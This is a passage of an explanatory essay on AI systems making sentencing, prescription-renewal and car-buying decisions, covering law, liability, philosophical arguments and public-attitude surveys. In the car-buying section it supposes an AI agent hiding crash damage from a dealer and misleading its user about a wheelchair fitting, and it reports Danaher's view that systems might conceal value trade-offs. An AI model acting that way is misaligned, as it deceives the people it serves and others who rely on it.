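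The European Union's AI Act is more permissive. As the Supreme Court Observer notes, it treats many judicial uses of AI as "high-risk", which means that courts may use them if they meet extra requirements. These uses include helping judges research the law or apply it to the facts of a case. Under the Act's preamble, a human must still make the final decision. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. A defendant in late 2026 therefore can't assume that a court's AI already has to meet these requirements.

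In August 2026, a US federal court considered whether someone can sue a judge for leaving a ruling to AI. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, T. Matthew Phillips had filed five motions in a Nevada family court, and Judge Mari Parlade denied them as frivolous because they lacked a required heading. Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He took the mistake as proof that an AI had read the motions and that the judge had never checked its work.

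The federal court dismissed the case without deciding whether Parlade had used AI. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, points out that nothing in the decision supports the allegation. Judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even those that are malicious or exceed their authority. The court reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial act and that Phillips had cited no legal authority showing that relying on AI took the ruling outside the judge's jurisdiction.

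The decision doesn't mean that judges may let AI decide cases. Immunity protects the judge from being sued, but a litigant can still appeal the ruling or ask a higher court to intervene. This arrangement is reasonable when the error is visible, such as a sentence above the legal maximum. It works less well when a judge has adopted an AI's sentence of eight years and the law allows three to ten. The sentence itself wouldn't show that an AI had chosen it, so the defendant might not know there was anything to challenge. Accountability in court therefore depends on disclosure of AI use as well as a judge's name on the ruling.

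### Who answers for a wrong renewal?

Utah's waiver protects Doctronic from some kinds of punishment but not from lawsuits. In its agreement with Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promised on behalf of the state's licensing division not to penalize the company for letting an unlicensed AI renew prescriptions, as long as it follows the agreed plan. The division also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on those renewals, provided the doctor doesn't deal directly with the patient or another healthcare provider. A patient who sees a doctor's name on a prescription could reasonably but mistakenly think the doctor has taken professional responsibility for it.

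The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and running its system. The company must report any harm it learns of, and if its work leads to claims against the state offices involved, it must cover them. The state can end the agreement at any time.

Suppose a woman taking apixaban bleeds badly after the chatbot fails to ask about her bruises. The agreement leaves her free to seek any legal remedy from Doctronic, but she might not win. A court might compare the chatbot with a careful doctor, or treat it as a product and ask whether it was defective. She would also have to show that the renewal caused the bleeding, and patients can bleed even when a doctor has prescribed the drug correctly. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes the liability rules as not fully settled and refers to contractual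 malpractice coverage for the AI's decisions. Insurance would make her more likely to be paid if she won, but wouldn't determine who was at fault.

A patient may also have trouble getting evidence. Doctronic promised to log every decision its AI makes, which should help show what the chatbot asked. But the waiver exempts the AI from a telehealth provider's usual duty to make medical records available to patients. Privacy laws still apply and may give her another way to get the records, though she shouldn't need a lawyer to find out why she received a drug.

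A state can't waive federal law, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to it and responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signaled it didn't plan to intervene. Not intervening wouldn't mean the FDA had approved the system or vouched for its safety, and the agency could still change its mind.

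*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* notes that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of diagnostic AI and monitoring once it is in use, but that the Act doesn't settle how to divide responsibility when a person and an AI reach a decision together.

A sensible division of blame would depend on what each party could have done to prevent the harm. Only Doctronic can make its chatbot ask about bruises, so the company should be responsible if the chatbot doesn't ask. If the patient mentioned bruises and a reviewing doctor approved the renewal anyway, the doctor should share the blame. Blaming only the doctor would give the company less reason to fix its chatbot and would punish her for errors she had no realistic chance of catching.

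### Who is bound when an agent buys the wrong car?

An AI agent can't own a car or pay damages, so the law holds the people and companies behind it responsible. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract for its user even if no person has reviewed the terms. If a buyer authorizes an agent to purchase a car and it accepts a dealer's offer, she is therefore probably bound, even if she had told the agent to make sure a wheelchair would fit and it doesn't, because the dealer couldn't have known about that instruction. Many car sales still require the buyer to sign loan and title papers, which gives her a last chance to refuse unless she has let the agent sign for her.

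A court could refuse to enforce a deal if an agent offered $360,000 for a $36,000 car, because the dealer must have noticed the extra zero. When both sides use software, it is harder to establish what anyone noticed. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on a cryptocurrency exchange that had canceled trades made by programs at about 250 times the market price. The court considered what the winning side's programmer had known, found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake, and held the exchange liable for canceling the trades. A dealer whose chatbot accepts a foolish offer might similarly argue that nobody set out to exploit a mistake.

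Sellers can also be responsible for what their software tells customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travelers. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answer. The ruling came from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts, but it would encourage a buyer whose dealership refused to honor a chatbot's offer.

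A buyer whose AI agent buys the wrong car has few easy remedies. The federal rule that lets Americans cancel some sales within three days doesn't cover cars bought at a dealership or online. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act can release people from certain mistakes they make when using a seller's software, such as ordering two of an item instead of one, but it doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the buyer's own agent. She may have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, but if the company's terms limited its liability to a $40 fee, she might recover very little of her loss from reselling the car.

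She could also be liable for her agent's dishonesty. If it hid crash damage to the car she was trading in, the dealer could ask a court to undo the sale or make her pay the difference, even if she never told it to lie.

Asking the buyer to confirm the purchase could make her legal position worse. Suppose the agent told her that the wheelchair would fit in the trunk, and she clicked "approve". The company could argue that she made the final decision, even though she had seen only the agent's summary of the listing. The click should count against her only if the agent also told her that nobody had checked the trunk's width.

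## If an AI decided as well as a person, would anything still be wrong?

If the agent checked the trunk properly, the buyer would have nothing to complain about. Most complaints about AI sentences and prescriptions concern mistakes, bias or bad advice, which better software would also fix. Some philosophers think people should still make at least some of these decisions, even if a program gave the same sentences as a careful, unbiased judge or chose the same treatments as a good doctor.

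### Someone to bear the weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that leaving a decision to an AI can wrong a defendant or a patient even if human experts would have decided the same way. She relies on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply for being human moral agents. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

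1. Anyone facing a life-changing decision, such as a prison sentence or the refusal of life-saving treatment, has a claim to recognition respect from whoever makes it.
2. Showing this respect means appreciating what the decision will do to this person's life and taking responsibility for it, which Susienka calls bearing the moral weight.
3. An AI can't do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.
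4. So a judge or doctor who leaves such a decision to an AI denies the person respect.

On this view, a judge who just reads out a number from a screen hasn't done his job. Requiring a person to sign off may not help, since people who can override software often feel pressure to go along with it.

Susienka considers the objection that if an AI sentenced everyone, it would at least treat everyone as equals. She replies that the AI would treat them all the same, but no judge would have recognized any of them as an equal. She also objects that AI assesses people by their zip codes and by what happened to others like them. That objection applies better to a risk score than to a language model that has read the whole case file. Judges also rely on their experience of similar people when they guess whether a robber will rob again.

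Human judges can fall short of Susienka's ideal too. In October 2025, UNC School of Law held a mock robbery trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jurors. The case was modeled on a real one in which a judge quickly convicted a juvenile and an appeals court upheld the decision. All three voted to acquit because the prosecution hadn't proved that the defendant shared the robbers' intent. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the mock trial, was the defense lawyer in the real case, so the mock trial isn't neutral evidence that the judge was wrong. But a hasty judge may give a defendant neither a careful decision nor much recognition.

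Susienka could answer that the hasty judge wrongs the defendant as well. A harder objection is that a better outcome can itself be a form of respect. Suppose a judge would give a man six years and a program would give him four, which is what he deserves. Imprisoning him for two extra years so that a person can sentence him face to face does not seem respectful. This objection works only if the AI decides better than the judge. If they decide equally well, having a judge do it takes up the court's time and money but doesn't leave the defendant worse off.

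Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option available, and that people the courts have treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge. Her argument therefore supports a waivable right to a human decision rather than a ban on AI judges.

She also worries about the people who hand decisions over. A judge who has to send a frightened drug courier to prison for ten years sees what the law does and may start to question it. If a program imposed the sentence, perhaps nobody with influence would notice. A court could reduce this danger by having judges hear some cases themselves, but the judges would have to take those cases seriously.

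### Punishment as blame

A quarantine and a prison sentence can both confine a man for a month, but only the sentence condemns him. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in the 1960s that condemnation is part of what makes something a punishment. If so, there is a further argument against AI judges:

1. A criminal sentence condemns the offender as well as taking away his freedom.
2. Only a member of the moral community, who can blame others and answer for their own conduct, can condemn anyone.
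3. An AI isn't a member of the moral community.
4. So an AI could have a man locked up, but it couldn't punish him.

Alrawashdeh defends something close to the third premise, arguing that people know torture is wrong partly because they have felt pain themselves, and that a computer that felt nothing could know this only superficially.

One reply is that judges condemn offenders on the public's behalf, and could still do so if software had worked out the length of the sentence. Mandatory minimums already work in a similar way, since the legislature picks, say, ten years and the judge announces it. But the length of a sentence also expresses how much the offender is to blame. If a program chose six years over four and nobody considered whether that was right, no person would have judged the offender to be that blameworthy.

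A judge could fix this by studying the program's reasons and adopting the sentence only if she agreed with it. The argument therefore counts against sentencing without a judge, but not against an AI that drafts sentences for one.

People who can blame someone can also choose not to. Eisha Jain, a law professor on the panel after the UNC mock trial, pointed out that jurors may refuse to convict even when the evidence supports guilt, which gives the public a check on the government. She doubted that an AI would ever ask why a case was a criminal matter. The trial didn't test this, because the AI jurors acquitted for lack of proof.

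### Reasons that people can challenge

Good results can also come from an unfair procedure. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives the example of an AI that recommends job applicants from every group at the same rate. The system could still be unjust if applicants had no way to correct its mistakes, or if its makers had shut disabled people out of its development. Applied to a court, the argument would be:

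1. A court may imprison someone only if it can justify the sentence to him.
2. He must be able to challenge the reasons before someone with the power to change the result.
3. An AI's sentence doesn't come with reasons he can challenge.
4. So the sentence wrongs him even if it is the right length.

The third premise was true of Eric Loomis's COMPAS score, whose formula was a trade secret. It is less convincing about language models, which can explain a sentencing decision at any length. Their explanations may not describe what really produced the decision, but the same is true of judges' explanations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research showing that stricter bail judges jail extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next most dangerous defendants. Such a judge would probably give a low-risk defendant a reason for jailing him, but wouldn't tell him that another judge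 would have let him go.

An appeal depends mainly on whether the stated reasons support the sentence. If a model recommended six years because the robber broke the cashier's arm, his lawyer could show that he never touched her. The lawyer would need to see the model's reasons and the facts it had used, but not how it worked, and a judge would have to be willing to reconsider. A court could therefore meet this objection with well-designed procedures. It would also have to give defendants enough help, because, as HIIG's *AI infused decisions and a spoonful of dignity* points out, a right to an explanation may be useless to people who can't assess one.

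### When nobody could have foreseen the harm

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn could cause harm for which nobody is responsible. With ordinary products, he thinks, responsibility follows control. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The argument about learning machines is:

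1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control, which requires being able to predict it.
2. A machine that learns can do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted.
3. So some of the harm it does is nobody's responsibility.

One of Matthias's examples is software that learns to recognize lung cancer cells and is meant for places with no experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to risk false alarms because missing a cancer would be worse. If it wrongly diagnoses a healthy woman with cancer, there is no expert nearby to check the result, but the programmer's design choice was still sensible. Matthias concludes that blaming the programmer would be unjust, provided everyone knew the software's limits beforehand.

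One reply is to assign responsibility in advance. A company can't foresee every mistake, but it knows there will be some, so it can agree to investigate them, compensate the victims and improve the software. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report that separates several gaps: there may be nobody to explain the harm, nobody to blame for it, nobody to pay for it and nobody with a duty to prevent it. An agreement can settle who must explain, pay for and prevent harm, but it can't make someone who took every reasonable precaution blameworthy.

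Philosophers disagree about how much it matters if nobody can rightly be blamed for an AI's decision. Danaher reports Daniel Tigard's view that in such cases it is a mistake to demand someone to blame, and there is no responsibility gap to fill. Alrawashdeh thinks victims lose something important. It can help them to tell a wrongdoer "you have wronged me", but saying so to a computer would be almost as absurd as accusing a heart attack of violating someone's right to life. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the dispute to a much older one about how much attitudes such as resentment matter.

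Medicine already has harms that are nobody's fault, such as a rare reaction to a drug that a doctor was right to prescribe. But doctors also make careless mistakes, and then the patient can demand an apology from the doctor. If an AI made as many mistakes as doctors do, and its makers had been careful, more patients would have nobody to blame. That would be a loss, though a small one compared with the injuries, and most patients would probably accept it if the AI made noticeably fewer mistakes.

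### The case for handing over tragic choices

Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap in tragic choices, where moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients, one aged 50 and the other 80, fails someone whichever she chooses.

Danaher borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why such choices trouble people afterward. A man who thinks he got married on a Friday, and then learns that it was a Saturday, drops the false belief. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and chooses Aruba, he may go on wishing he had seen New York. Moral conflicts are like the second case. The doctor may have good reasons for saving the younger patient and still feel that she failed the older one.

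People facing a tragic choice can pretend that there is no conflict, take responsibility and live with the guilt, or ask someone else to decide. Asking another person only moves the distress, as social media companies do when they pay moderators to look at traumatic material so users don't have to. Danaher assumes that today's machines don't suffer, so letting them decide could spare everyone the burden, as long as nobody blames the doctor for the machine's decision.

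Danaher limits this to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take the competing values into account. He also wants people to keep making enough moral decisions to stay good at it.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a choice doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can be blameless, and that blaming people for the outcome of a tragic choice is often unfair. He admits that organizations might call an ordinary decision tragic to avoid blame, and wants open discussion before anyone delegates.

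Danaher wants to relieve people of a burden that Susienka thinks they should bear. Danaher has the better case when a doctor must choose between two dying patients, because her guilt doesn't help the one she couldn't save. His argument is weaker for sentencing, where a judge's unease might make her reread the file and find that she was wrong. Danaher also thinks it can be better for a system to hide how it traded one value against another, so that people don't have to confront the choice. But a defendant who wants to appeal needs to know how the court weighed his addiction against the danger to the public.

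### Why sentencing is the hardest case

The objections don't apply equally to the three kinds of decision.

| Objection | Criminal sentence | Medical treatment | Car purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody bears the weight | Strong, since it can cost someone years of freedom | Strong for ending life support, weak for renewing a tablet | Weak |
| Nobody can express blame | Strong, since a sentence condemns | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
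| Nobody gives reasons that people can challenge | Strong, since the state is using force | Fairly strong, since patients need reasons to give informed consent | Weak, since the buyer can ask questions or refuse the car |
| Nobody is responsible | Moderate, since a court can accept responsibility in advance | Moderate, since a company can agree to pay, but patients may have nobody to blame | Weak for money, stronger if the car injures someone |

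Most of the objections are strongest in sentencing because the court uses force against someone who can't refuse, and does so to condemn him. A patient who agrees to let an AI choose between two acne creams has given up any claim to a doctor's decision. An unconscious patient on life support can't agree, so Susienka's argument is much stronger in that case, unless the patient agreed beforehand.

The buyer asked the agent to find her a car and can change her mind until it commits her to a purchase. Nobody is judging her, and the agent has no authority over her when it carries out her instructions. The dealer and other road users didn't ask for an AI, but they are owed honesty and a reasonably safe car whether a person or a machine chooses it.

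### What people accept

Many people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions, even when things turn out well. In 2018 Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, had people in the US and Canada read short descriptions of a decision and rate how acceptable it was for a person or a computer to make it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were:

| Decision | Made by people | Made by a computer |
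|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, but the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

In the last row, the computer and the doctor made the same decision with the same good result, but people preferred the doctor. The computer that saved the child even scored slightly lower than the doctor whose patient died, although those ratings come from separate experiments with somewhat different descriptions.

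People were more willing to let a computer advise than decide. Of 100 people asked who should decide about the surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice. When people could compare the two, they were also much more likely to choose the computer if it had a better record. Only 7% chose it when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% did when the computer's rate was 95%. But when each person rated only one of them, a higher success rate made no significant difference. Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it claim to feel emotions made no significant difference either.

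These stories were short and invented, and people had much less experience of AI in 2018. But later research also finds resistance to AI in medicine and law. AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans* describes an international study, led by the University of Turku, of decisions about coma patients.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2018 US survey in which 42% of people found it acceptable to use risk scores in parole decisions and 56% didn't. It also describes a 2024 study by Kim and Peng, in which Americans generally preferred human judges but members of racial and ethnic minorities were more favorable to AI judges than the majority was. If this is because they expect human judges to treat them unfairly, the result reflects their view of the courts as much as their view of AI.

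*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 488 people in Germany about AI that gives legal advice and AI that proposes how to settle a dispute in place of a human judge. Respondents identified a wide variety of risks and benefits. The paper also cites an earlier German survey covering 71 uses of AI, in which people saw deciding legal cases as very risky and of little benefit to society.

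CarEdge's customers clearly accept a buying agent, but they chose to pay for one, so their behavior doesn't show what most buyers would want.

None of this shows whether a system deserves trust. *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018) found that people's attitudes depended on whether they had already encountered computers making that kind of decision. Some attempts to imitate this experience made people more willing to accept AI, although the AI hadn't improved. People may also be satisfied with a bad system because they can't tell it is bad, as seems to have happened with the weaker agent in Anthropic's market.

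Public acceptance still matters for courts, because people can't take their case to a different justice system. Courts sentence people in the public's name, and it is hard to see how a machine could do that if most of the public thinks it has no right to. Witnesses might also become less willing to cooperate. An elected legislature should therefore decide openly whether to allow AI sentencing. Defendants would still need a way to challenge the program, since a majority could approve of one that treated a minority unfairly. For a car agent, the buyer's consent matters most, and a neighbor's dislike of AI is no reason to stop her using one.

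### Governing and completing a task

In November 2026, AI leaders disagreed over a related question, whether humanity should hand authority to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought it should in many cases, if the AI systems were far more intelligent than people. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, publicly opposed a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible".

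Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its original report, which quoted Amodei as saying in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.

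Amodei's two positions are compatible if the life-critical cases are tasks like driving. But some decisions are both a task and an act of government. Sentencing a robber resembles a task because the court reads one file and decides one sentence. It also uses the state's power against someone who never agreed to it, and thousands of such sentences together determine how harshly a country punishes. In medicine, an AI that helps a patient choose between two drugs is completing a task for her, but one that decides which patients in a crowded hospital get a ventilator is governing them.
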